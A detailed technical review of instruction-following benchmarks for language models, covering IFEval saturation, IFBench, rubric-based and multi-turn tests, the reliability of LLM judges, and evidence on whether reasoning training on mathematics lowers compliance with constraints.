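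When two models are tested on the same prompts, the prompts that only one of them passes are the useful evidence for comparing them. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval, a gap of about ten prompts. That gap would be convincing if the models differed on only those ten prompts, but weak if they differed on 60, with V3 alone passing 35 and R1 alone passing 25. Published scores alone don't show how many prompts the models differed on.

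Scores also depend on how each prompt is worded. Dong and colleagues wrote nine close variants of every IFEval prompt. Some only rephrased it, some added a harmless extra condition, and some changed a setting, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed both the original and all nine variants for only 78.4% of them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 92.1% and 71.0%.

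Random variation in the output explains only part of that fall. When Dong and colleagues ran Llama ten times on the same wording, it passed all ten times on 85.6% of prompts. By the compounding formula, ten independent attempts at GPT-5's original rate would all succeed about 66% of the time. Its actual rate was 78.4%, which suggests that failures cluster on certain prompts. This comparison is rough because some variants are harder than the originals.

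### IFBench and constraints that models haven't practised

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. A high score could mean that a model was good at following constraints in general or that it had been trained on IFEval's 25 constraint types. Developers had trained models on these types. For example, the Nemotron-4 340B technical report, cited by Pyatkin and colleagues, describes making training data by attaching constraints from IFEval's list to synthetic requests. A model trained this way could do well on IFEval without having seen any of its prompts.

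IFBench tests constraints outside that list. Pyatkin and colleagues asked people who use language models what constraints they had tried, wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, and kept those that a Python function could check, which left 58 new types. One requires every nth word to be French, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. Others require an emoji after every sentence or an exact copy of part of the request.

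Most of the 300 prompts attach one or two of these constraints to a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers chose requests left out of the public release so that models were unlikely to have trained on them. A smaller group are standalone tasks, such as counting from 10 to 50 and printing only the multiples of 7. People checked every prompt to make sure the constraint suited the request, since a rule about code makes no sense in a request for a summary. The researchers also tried to exclude prompts where a model could satisfy either the task or the constraint but not both.

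IFBench has a second, multi-turn setting in which the model receives a request and an existing answer, then has to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. This separates following the constraint from doing the original task.

Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. The finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, for instance, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this gap to overfitting on familiar constraints.

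The number of constraints per prompt can't explain the gap, because IFBench prompts have at most two and IFEval prompts have up to three. Difficulty could explain some of it. An earlier version of the Tülu model, from before its final reinforcement learning, scored only 7.0 on IFBench's word-level constraints, which include the rule about prime numbers. That rule is hard enough that a model could fail it without overfitting. Formatting is a somewhat fairer comparison, and the same model scored 94.2 on IFEval's formatting constraints and 35.2 on IFBench's. But some of IFBench's formatting constraints are also hard, such as nesting brackets five levels deep.

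A training experiment gives more direct support for overfitting. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on 29 constraints of their own plus a varying number of IFEval's constraint types. Adding more of IFEval's types raised IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench scores. So at least part of a high IFEval score can come from training that helps less on other constraints. Researchers would need new constraints no harder than the old ones to measure how large that part is.

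### How far IFEval has saturated

A test saturates when so many models score near the top that it no longer separates them. In Alibaba Cloud's 2026 results for Qwen3.5, six leading models from five developers score between 90.9 and 94.8 on IFEval. Each score has a margin of error of roughly two points, so most of those models are too close to rank. The same six are further apart on IFBench, where they score between 58.0 and 76.5.

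Small models also score nearly as high as large ones on IFEval. Qwen reports 89.8 for a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, slightly above the 88.9 it gives for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 30 times as large. On IFBench the larger model leads by almost ten points, 69.0 to 59.2.

IFBench scores are rising too. Qwen lists its older 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 51.7 and the newer Qwen3.5-27B at 76.5, while their IFEval scores are 87.8 and 95.0. IFBench's 58 constraint types have been public since 2025, so developers can now train on them as they did on IFEval's. A high IFBench score was good evidence that a model could handle unfamiliar constraints when the test was new, but it is weaker evidence for models trained since.

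Because IFEval is saturated, it can reveal serious damage to a strong model but leaves little room to show that reasoning training has helped one. A model that starts at 94% can gain only about four points before only faulty prompts remain, though it can lose far more. A gain of about two points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Weaker models, like the Qwen base model that started between 66% and 70%, still have room to improve or get worse.

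## How open-ended and multi-part instructions are judged

A program can't check tone, scope, or whether the building manager's notice suits people who are still learning English. Nobody can list in advance every wording that would count as friendly or off the subject. For example, a program that checked tone by searching for "please" and "thank you" would pass a rude notice if it used both, and would also fail a warm notice that didn't use either.

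Researchers used to ask a person or a strong model to give a response one overall score, or to choose between two responses. An overall score doesn't show which constraint a response broke, and graders disagree about how much to deduct when a response meets four conditions and misses the fifth. In many newer tests, an LLM judges the response separately on each item in a rubric, which is a list of yes/no criteria for that prompt.

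### Breaking a request into yes/no questions

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) turns 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction, which becomes eight questions, asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. A program could check for the word "CUSTOMER", but only a reader could tell whether five of the reviews are positive. Even a small lapse makes the answer no, as when one review runs to two sentences instead of one. The final score is the share of all questions answered yes, which is the same as constraint-level accuracy.

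Graders agreed more when they used the questions. Three experts graded five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. The researchers used each set of grades to determine which of two models had done better. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.28 for the overall marks and 0.53 for the questions. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since the experts had already read the responses before they answered the questions.

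A vague instruction can still lead to a vague rubric question. One of the easier InFoBench instructions is to create a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and graders have to decide whether the questionnaire is "helpful". The manager's rubric could include "Is the notice suitable for people learning English?", which has the same problem. "Would someone who knows 1,000 English words understand every sentence?" is easier to answer consistently, but the manager never set that standard. Whoever writes the rubric has to interpret the request, and a response loses no marks for breaking a condition the rubric leaves out.

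For InFoBench, one expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second had to agree that the questions were clear and covered one thing each. Other teams use a model to produce the questions. *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual test, used GPT-4o to extract them, and two people checked a 10% sample for missing or invented requirements.

### Adding one constraint at a time

IFEval's prompts differ in both topic and number of constraints, so a low score on prompts with more constraints could be due to either difference. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the task the same and adds constraints one at a time. A request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990, and so on up to five constraints. In another series, the user asks how US states got their names, then asks for the answer in the style of Shakespeare,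 then for a touch of humor as well.

For open-ended instructions, the judge sees every earlier version of the request along with the final one. It must identify what each version added and give a yes/no verdict for each constraint. The results include accuracy per prompt and per constraint at each level, as well as the number of levels a model passes before its first failure, which was around three for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

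All 13 models did worse as constraints accumulated. This design rules out a change of topic as the cause. But the constraints are added in a fixed order, so the later ones may be harder to follow. For example, being funny in Shakespearean English may be harder than just writing in it.

### When one condition depends on another

Some constraints apply only if the model has first done something else correctly. Wen, Ke and colleagues built ComplexBench to test these in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024). It has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes/no questions. In a "chain", the model completes several tasks in order, and in a "selection", it follows one branch or another depending on a condition. For example, the model must describe the Mona Lisa in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise.

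ComplexBench scores each question 1 for yes and 0 for no. It then multiplies that score by the scores of all the question's prerequisites, so a response that fails one question also fails every question that depends on it.

Suppose the manager writes, "If the water will be off for more than three hours, write residents a letter of under 100 words in a friendly tone. Otherwise, write a one-line text message." The water will be off for four hours, so the model should write a letter. Instead, it writes a friendly one-line text message with the right day and times.

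| Question | Depends on | Answer by itself | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it give the right day and times? | nothing | yes | yes |
| 2. Is it a letter? | nothing | no | no |
| 3. Is it under 100 words? | question 2 | yes | no |
| 4. Is the tone friendly? | question 2 | yes | no |

The message scores 75% without the dependency rule, mostly for qualities the manager wanted in a letter, and 25% with it. Prompt-level accuracy is the same either way, because a response that fails a prerequisite has already failed the prompt.

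With the rule, ComplexBench's scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of responses 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% without it. But the rule is harsh on chains of tasks, because every question about a later task depends on the answers about the task before it. A response that goes one word over the limit in the first task also fails the second, even if it does the second perfectly.

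GPT-4 scored 88.1% where constraints simply applied together, 76.6% on chains and 67.5% where requests combined chains with selections. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, since one early mistake loses several marks. The same rule can magnify improvements. Qin, Li and colleagues reported a 5.2-point gain on chains after training their model to reason about instructions. Part of that gain may come from later successes that early mistakes had previously canceled.

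Wen and colleagues also had to stop models from doing well by luck, because the first branch was correct in about 70% of the two-branch requests people had written. They wrote matching versions with a different condition, such as a painting of a galloping horse instead of the Mona Lisa, so that each branch was correct equally often. When conditions were nested inside other conditions, GPT-4 got every version of a request right only 14.9% of the time.

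### Rubrics for whole conversations

In a conversation, users state a rule once and expect the model to follow it from then on. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta, covers this with 1,645 dialogs. People wrote all the prompts and rubrics, and the same person wrote both for a given dialog, which makes the rubric less likely to misrepresent the request.

| Type of instruction | Dialogs | Average criteria | Average turns | GPT-5's score |
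|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex request in a single turn | 402 | 7.4 | 1 | 86.9% |
| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 73.9% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 72.8% |

Scores are prompt-level, meaning that a response fails if it misses any criterion. One rubric, for a request about hikes in the Ozarks, has seven criteria, including the order of the hikes, the format of their durations and the replacement of two trails from the previous turn. The sample response met six of them and failed because its headings were bold but not italic and underlined.

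GPT-5 had the highest average of the models tested, at 77.9%. It scored 13 points lower on instructions from earlier turns than on single-turn requests. The rubrics for the earlier-turn instructions were shorter, so the number of criteria can't explain the gap. The test set includes only prompts on which a particular model had failed, which makes all the scores lower than they would be on ordinary requests.

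Scale AI's *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has a much simpler rubric, with one yes/no question per conversation. Of its 273 conversations, 69 test whether a model still follows an instruction from the first turn. In one of them, a user planning a children's film festival says never to recommend films with a UK rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films from different cultures. The other conversations test related abilities, such as remembering that the user's girlfriend has a nut allergy when asked for dessert recipes, or returning to an earlier version of a schedule.

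Human graders found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the first-turn instruction in 58.6% of conversations, OpenAI's o1-preview in 34.3% and GPT-4o in 14.3%. o1-preview, the only reasoning model of the six tested, did better than Claude at editing the right version, 39.0% to 24.4%. The models come from different companies and differ in far more than reasoning training, so these results can't show whether it improves one ability and harms another. The scores are low by design, because the researchers accepted only conversations on which at least three of the six models failed.

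### ComplexIF's constraints, spread over a conversation

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, combined both kinds of checking in one test. One part has 1,245 tasks with constraints that a program checks. The other has 1,471 tasks with rubrics. The researchers built the first part in five steps:

1. A language model takes a request from an older test, such as InFoBench, and strips out its constraints, leaving only a topic.
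2. The system draws between one and three constraints from IFBench.
3. A model playing the user plans a conversation of four to ten turns on the topic. It asks only for content, so its requests can't contradict the constraints.
4. A model works each constraint into one of the user's turns. The first always goes in the opening turn and any others go in later ones. A program throws the task out if a number or quoted phrase has changed.
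5. A strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, plays the assistant. It then writes up to eight final responses, and the task survives only if at least one of them meets every constraint.

The model under test sees the conversation so far, including the strong model's replies, and writes only the last response. In one task, the user wants a poem that puts an unquoted explanation after every quoted phrase. Two turns later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. In the final request, the user asks for something "timeless and elegant" without repeating either rule. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both rules.

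The filter in the fifth step addresses a weakness of IFEval, which has some prompts that no response can satisfy. The filter keeps only tasks that a strong model solved at least once, though a later update to the checkers overturned three of those solutions. Its drawback is that it also removes combinations of constraints that are possible to satisfy but too hard for that model.

The researchers tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, meeting every constraint on 48.4% of the program-checked tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The company-hosted models ran with thinking on and nearly all the open ones with it off, so the gap between those two groups has more than one possible cause. Averaged over all 14, the results by number of constraints were:

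| Constraints in the task | Tasks with all constraints met | Individual constraints met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 40.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 37.6% |

Stronger models scored higher with one constraint, but most lost a similar proportion of their score as constraints were added. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 40.7% with one constraint to 15.3% with three, and Gemma 4 31B fell from 38.6% to 12.1%. Only the two Gemini models kept about half of their single-constraint score.

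Xu and colleagues conclude that adding constraints doesn't make each one harder to meet, and that prompt-level accuracy falls because each added constraint is another chance to fail. Vasileva found that each added constraint did make the others harder to meet. The filter may explain the difference. A three-constraint task was kept only if the strong model met all three constraints in one response, so the filter removed hard constraints more thoroughly from these tasks than from single-constraint ones. The constraints in the longer tasks are probably easier on average, which could hide a real drop in accuracy from combining them. The rise from 33.4% to 40.1% is consistent with this.

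The second part of ComplexIF starts from AdvancedIF's prompts and has 10,003 rubric items, about seven per task. A program checks about a fifth of them, and LLM judges check the rest. In one task, the system prompt tells the model to act as Pixel, a playful social media adviser whose knowledge ends in early 2023 and who must say so if asked about later trends. The user asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful tone but presented its advice as the latest playbook, so it failed the item about admitting what it didn't know.

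Models met 90.6% of individual rubric items but only 37.5% of program-checked constraints. This doesn't show that semantic instructions are easier in general, because the program-checked constraints come from IFBench, which was designed to use hard ones. Misses added up in tasks with more items, so models passed an average of 75.7% of tasks with one to three items but 28.3% of those with 15 to 20, although only 24 tasks were that long.

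Claude Opus 4.6 led this part with 76.5%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 72.9%. Claude had an advantage because it wrote the tasks and the filter kept only those it had solved at least once. Gemini led on the program-checked tasks without this advantage, since GPT-5.4 and Claude supplied the solutions.

### Ten turns and fifty turns

In ComplexIF, where conversations have four to ten user turns, length had no detectable effect on how often models solved a task. The share of models solving a task rose by 0.53 percentage points per extra turn (standard error 0.46). The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.4 points per turn to a rise of 1.4, so a fall of more than about two points between four turns and ten is unlikely. Models also met constraints from the first turn as often as those introduced just before the end. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues likewise found no trend with length in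 *MultiChallenge*, where conversations have at most ten turns.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found a clear decline over 50 turns. They took 1,446 constraints from real chatbot conversations and built 1,400 conversations in which a simulated person asks a new question at every turn. An LLM judge checks each reply against all the constraints then in force. Averaged over 11 models, accuracy fell between the first and last turns in each of these conditions:

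| How the user gives constraints | Average fall from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% |
| Three at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost 12% or less with a single constraint, 25% with three constraints given at the start, and 40% when the three were given one at a time.

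The 63% figure exaggerates the effect of length because it compares a turn with one constraint to a turn with three, and the compounding chance of missing a constraint would by itself produce a large drop. But after the third constraint was added, accuracy was also lower than in conversations that started with all three, so adding constraints over time seems to reduce accuracy somewhat.

Forgetting that starts only after ten turns probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the two tests. In Canaverde and colleagues' results, when the user replaced the constraint every ten turns, accuracy jumped back up at each replacement and then declined again before the next, so some loss occurred within ten turns.

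The conversation history also differs. SEQUOR's contains the model's own replies, including its mistakes, while ComplexIF's contains replies from a strong model. In the poem example, those replies already follow the rules, so the model can copy them. ComplexIF's conversations develop a single piece of work, while SEQUOR's move to a new question each time. No experiment has yet tested the effects of these differences separately.

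In ComplexIF, up to nine turns of conversation between a constraint and the answer did no measurable harm, so distance alone doesn't necessarily cause violations. This matters for the trade-off view, which rests partly on the idea that text in between weakens the constraint. A reasoning trace may have a different effect, because it contains the model's own drafting rather than finished replies that follow the rules.

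### How well judges agree with people

All of these rubric scores depend on the judge being right. Several teams have checked their judge against human graders:

| Test | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | GPT-4 | 89% of yes/no answers |
| ComplexBench, open-ended questions | GPT-4 | 86% of yes/no answers |
| MultiChallenge | GPT-4o or Claude | 94% of verdicts |
| AdvancedIF | o3-mini | F1 score of 0.72 |

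The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and drops with both false alarms and misses, so it isn't comparable with the percentages. For InFoBench, GPT-4 was closer to the experts than paid online workers were (84%). GPT-4 cost $19 for the 50 instructions, and the experts cost about $1,400.

How well judges agree with people depends heavily on the wording of the question. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues gave judges the full conversation and general criteria for passing, they agreed with people only 37% of the time. The six models failed about three-quarters of the conversations, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have agreed with people far more often. These judges must have passed many bad responses, presumably because they missed the same buried details as the models they were grading. With a specific question, such as whether any of the desserts contains nuts, a judge doesn't have to work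 out which detail matters.

Model judges are also poor at counting. On ComplexBench questions that a rule can answer, GPT-4 agreed with people 82% of the time. Agreement rose to 95% when a model only picked out the relevant text and a program checked it.

People don't always agree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), agreement between GPT-4o-mini and two experts was 0.82 on 250 responses, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. The gap was smaller in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behavior rather than instruction following, with a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people.

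Some disagreements between the judge and human graders are about what the instruction means. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model given the prompt "Explain a belief" defined the word "belief", which the judge accepted but the human graders didn't. The paper reports 176 cases in which the judge saw a strong link between instruction and response and people saw a weak one. Most were of this kind.

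Judges can also be too strict. Canaverde and colleagues had models write some responses that followed a constraint and others that deliberately broke it. Their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly rejected 98.8% of the responses written to break the constraint but accepted only 88.3% of those written to follow it. If such errors are independent, a response that meets three constraints would pass all three checks only 0.883³ ≈ 69% of the time. People inspected only a subset of the responses, so some of those written to follow the constraint may have broken it. Still, SEQUOR's scores for three constraints are probably too low. A constant error rate would not produce the decline over 50 turns.

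### What happens when the judge changes

Few teams have tested how changing the judge affects a whole set of results. Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses to ComplexIF's rubric tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of them on average, GPT-OSS 120B 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. For a typical model, the judges' highest and lowest scores were 7.1 points apart. But the judges ranked the 14 models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

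On single items the judges were much less reliable than their raw agreement suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of the items they judged. But most items pass, so two judges would agree about 85% of the time by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining 15% they achieved:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.945 − 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85) = 0.63

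Without rounding, the highest agreement between any two judges was 0.64, and the lowest, between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B, was 0.53. Xu and colleagues suggest that these disagreements average out over thousands of items, which would explain how noisy verdicts can produce a stable ranking.

Averaging can't remove a judge's bias towards a particular model. The researchers checked whether GPT-OSS 120B favored its own responses and found no clear sign that it did, since it overrated other weak models just as much. Claude Opus 4.6 seems more likely to be biased. Its scores for itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about eight points above the average of the other two judges' scores, while its score for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than five points above. It was also the only judge to rank Sonnet ahead of both Gemini models. It may favor the style of Claude models, or its scores may reflect real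 strengths that the other judges missed. The other two judges also ranked Opus first, so its first place doesn't depend on its own scores.

Two models' rubric scores are therefore comparable only if the same judge graded both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.7% with GPT-5.5 as judge. Sonnet's score is higher, but all three judges ranked Gemini above it. Likewise, a figure such as "77.9% on AdvancedIF" means 77.9% as judged by o3-mini. A judge's verdict that a particular response failed a particular item is weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to read the response.

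Studies of reasoning training need more than a stable ranking. The 14 models' average scores ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%, and models that far apart are fairly easy to rank. But training often changes a model's score by only two or three points. It can also change the length and style of responses, and earlier research that Xu and colleagues cite found that judges tend to prefer longer responses. A higher score for instruction following might therefore reflect only longer responses.

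Using several judges helps somewhat. All three judges scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 above Sonnet 4.5, by 2.7, 1.4 and 1.1 points, so the ranking doesn't depend on which of them graded. But with 1,471 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so the difference could still be due to chance.

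## Does training on mathematics and code carry over to instructions?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code usually raises or lowers a model's instruction-following scores by a few points. Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning traces often lowers them by much more, especially when the traces contain no requests with constraints. There is little evidence that either kind of training improves instruction following by itself. The evidence of harm comes largely from MathIF, a test built by Fu and colleagues, and from their training experiments with it.

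### Constraints on mathematics problems

A reasoning model might do badly on IFEval only because most of the prompts are writing tasks and the model was trained on mathematics. To rule this out, Fu and colleagues built MathIF, which attaches constraints to mathematics problems. Its 420 prompts use 90 problems from each of four collections, which range from primary-school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad questions, and all 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Equal numbers of prompts have one, two and three constraints.

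A three-constraint prompt in this style might ask for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20 and require that the response contain no commas, include the word "condition", and end with "Any other questions?" A reply of "210" would be correct but would break the last two constraints. A program checks the constraints and, separately, whether the final answer is right.

The researchers tested 23 reasoning models, including these seven:

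| Model | All constraints met | Problems solved without constraints | Problems solved with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 68.1% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4% | 71.2% | 54.1% |
| s1-32B | 21.0% | 62.9% | 61.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7.6% | 44.1% | 44.3% |

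Qwen3-14B did best, with a prompt-level accuracy of only 50.71%. Model size mattered less than model family. For example, Qwen3-4B did about as well as a distilled Llama model more than 15 times as large.

Across the 23 models, those that were better at solving the problems without constraints also tended to be better at meeting the constraints. The correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about +0.77, whereas a simple trade-off between reasoning and obedience would make it negative. This doesn't show that training on mathematics helps models follow instructions, since some developers may train more thoroughly on everything. The scores also can't show what reasoning training changed, because they don't include the same models before that training.

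Fu and colleagues also found that 21 of the 23 models solved fewer problems when the prompt included constraints. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 36.4%. So constraints can make problems harder to solve, but that could happen even if reasoning training did not reduce compliance. Some of the drop may also come from marking errors, because a program has to find the final answer in a response that could be in capitals, in Chinese or in quotation marks.

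The researchers then sorted four models' responses by whether the answer was right and whether all the constraints were met. Few responses met both criteria, so the researchers concluded that models often sacrifice one for the other. But success at either was uncommon. Qwen3-0.6B met all the constraints on 27.9% of prompts and solved 32.1% of the problems. If the two were unrelated, it would do both on 0.279 × 0.321, or about 9%, of prompts, solve the problem but break a constraint on 23%, and meet the constraints but get the answer wrong on 19%. Doing both would be the rarest of these three outcomes even without a trade-off.

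### Training the same models in different ways

The experiment that bears most directly on the question started from four Qwen2.5 base models, two of them general and two specialized in mathematics. Fu and colleagues trained each one on problems from a set of about 40,000 mathematics questions. They compared three routes:

- fine-tuning on about 18,000 correct reasoning traces from a stronger model, QwQ-32B
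- the same fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO
- reinforcement learning alone

They also tried reinforcement learning alone with a small format reward for using the markers around the reasoning. The table gives prompt-level accuracy on MathIF, in percent:

| Base model | Before training | Traces | Traces, then RL | RL alone | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
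| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 7.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 7.86 |

Without the format reward, every model scored lower after every kind of training, but only Qwen2.5-7B's score changed by much. The other nine drops were all 2.14 points or less, or at most nine prompts. For two scores near 10% on separate sets of 420 prompts, the 95% margin on the difference is about four points. The margin is probably somewhat smaller here because the prompts were the same.

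All 12 comparisons show a fall, which looks more convincing, but they aren't independent. Three comparisons share each starting score, so if a base model happened to get a few extra prompts right, all three would show a fall.

The result is clearer for Qwen2.5-7B, which met every constraint on 67 prompts before training, 33 after learning from traces, 32 after traces and reinforcement learning, and 44 after reinforcement learning alone. The two larger falls are well outside the margin, and the 5.5-point fall from reinforcement learning alone is slightly outside its margin of 4.6.

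Even this model had little instruction-following ability to lose. A base model can meet some constraints by accident, since a short answer stays under a maximum word count and most answers don't contain a forbidden word. We can't infer from a fall from 16% to 8% what would happen to a model that starts at 85%, which has much more to lose but has also learned the skill more thoroughly.

Results with the format reward weaken the argument that the trade-off is inherent. Qwen2.5-7B trained with this reward met every constraint on 61 prompts, six fewer than before training, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. Its average on five mathematics tests still rose from 13.59 to 24.80, although it reached 28.39 without the format reward. The benefit of the format reward is uncertain, because the 17-prompt gap between the two versions is about the size of the margin of error. The gap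 might also come partly from scoring. Fu and colleagues note that models that don't mark off their reasoning tend to do worse on MathIF, and a checker is more likely to fail a response when it can't locate the start of the answer.

MathIF appeared in the ACL conference proceedings in July 2026. In that version's abstract, Fu and colleagues repeat their claims almost word for word, including that reinforcement learning for reasoning and training on traces often reduce compliance.

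### Do longer traces cause the violations?

Fu and colleagues grouped three models' responses by the length of the reasoning trace and found that compliance fell as traces got longer. Problem difficulty may partly explain this, because models write longer traces for harder problems and also meet fewer constraints on them. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73.3% of the easier GSM8K prompts but only 18.3% of the harder AIME prompts. The number of constraints can't explain this gap, because it was balanced across the sources.

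Harder problems could lower compliance even if a model attends to the constraints just as well. A hard problem tends to need a longer written solution, which makes a word limit harder to keep. The researchers also capped each output at 16,384 tokens, so a model that reached the cap while still working on an AIME problem would miss a required closing phrase. Two of the 32-billion-parameter models, OlympicCoder and Open-Reasoner-Zero, followed the constraints slightly better on AIME than on GSM8K, so difficulty doesn't lower compliance in every model.

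A better test is to lengthen the reasoning trace on the same problem. The researchers did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by adding the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning. Constraint-level accuracy on the 90 GSM8K prompts fell steadily as they increased the number of additions from two to eight. The weights and problems stayed the same, so difficulty can't be the cause. But this was one small model on easy problems, and forcing it to reconsider a finished answer may do harm that the longer reasoning needed for a hard problem would not.

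They also changed trace length through training. Starting from the same distilled model, they ran reinforcement learning on mathematics with different limits on response length. A correct answer received no reward if the response exceeded the limit, so a low limit favored short traces.

| Longest response allowed in training | All constraints met | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
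| No further training | 17.14% | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 39.82 |

The extremes fit the trade-off view, since the model with the shortest responses followed instructions best and was the worst at mathematics. The gap in compliance between the 1,000-token and 8,000-token models is 20 prompts, slightly less than the margin. The middle of the table fits less well, because training with a 4,000-token limit raised the mathematics score by almost four points and lowered compliance by only one prompt. Doubling the limit then lowered compliance further without improving the mathematics score.

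Repeating the constraints at the end of the trace gave similarly uneven results. Qwen3-32B's prompt-level accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained less than one point in constraint-level accuracy, while the share of problems it solved fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. If following constraints and reasoning drew on the same limited capacity, such a small gain in one shouldn't have come with such a large loss in the other. The interruption itself may have disrupted the solution. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length instead would help to show whether it did.

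### When the starting model already follows instructions

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces has done the most damage to models that were good at following instructions. Fu and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models with reasoning models that other developers had trained from them, using IFEval and FollowBench:

| Starting model | Reasoning model | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
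| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4 → 78.7 | 61.8 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 81.0 → 58.0 | 60.1 → 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0 → 57.1 | 59.1 → 46.7 |

Drops of 12 to 23 points on IFEval are far too large to be due to chance. They are also consistent with the studies by Huan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, in which distillation did far more damage than reinforcement learning on mathematics.

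These results don't show that reasoning is the cause, because fine-tuning on any narrow set of examples can make a model worse at things the examples leave out. Ettinger and colleagues found signs of this while choosing data for Olmo 3 Instruct. They fine-tuned an older Olmo model on a general mixture of 100,000 examples, which gave it an IFEval score of 61.7. Adding mathematics examples lowered the score to 54.0, the largest fall of any addition. Adding safety examples lowered it to 56.0, and adding code or science examples lowered it to 57.3. Much of the fall may therefore have nothing to do with mathematics.

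They ran a similar experiment for Olmo 3 Think, starting with 100,000 reasoning examples and adding up to 100,000 from one other source at a time:

| Fine-tuning data | IFEval | MATH (mathematics problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples only | 35.7 | 74.6 |
| Plus ordinary chat | 48.8 | 74.0 |
| Plus requests with constraints | 70.4 | 74.5 |
| Plus another set of reasoning traces | 53.4 | 82.0 |

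Adding requests with constraints nearly doubled the IFEval score and left the mathematics score almost unchanged. A model can therefore learn mathematics and instruction following from the same kind of training, although this one's score on a coding test fell from 35.4 to 25.0. The last row is the clearest hint in these experiments that reasoning data can help with instructions. Adding traces from SYNTHETIC-2, which the developers list under mathematics, raised the IFEval score by almost 18 points. But the two sets of traces could also differ in how they present their final answers, and that alone might affect a constraint checker's results.

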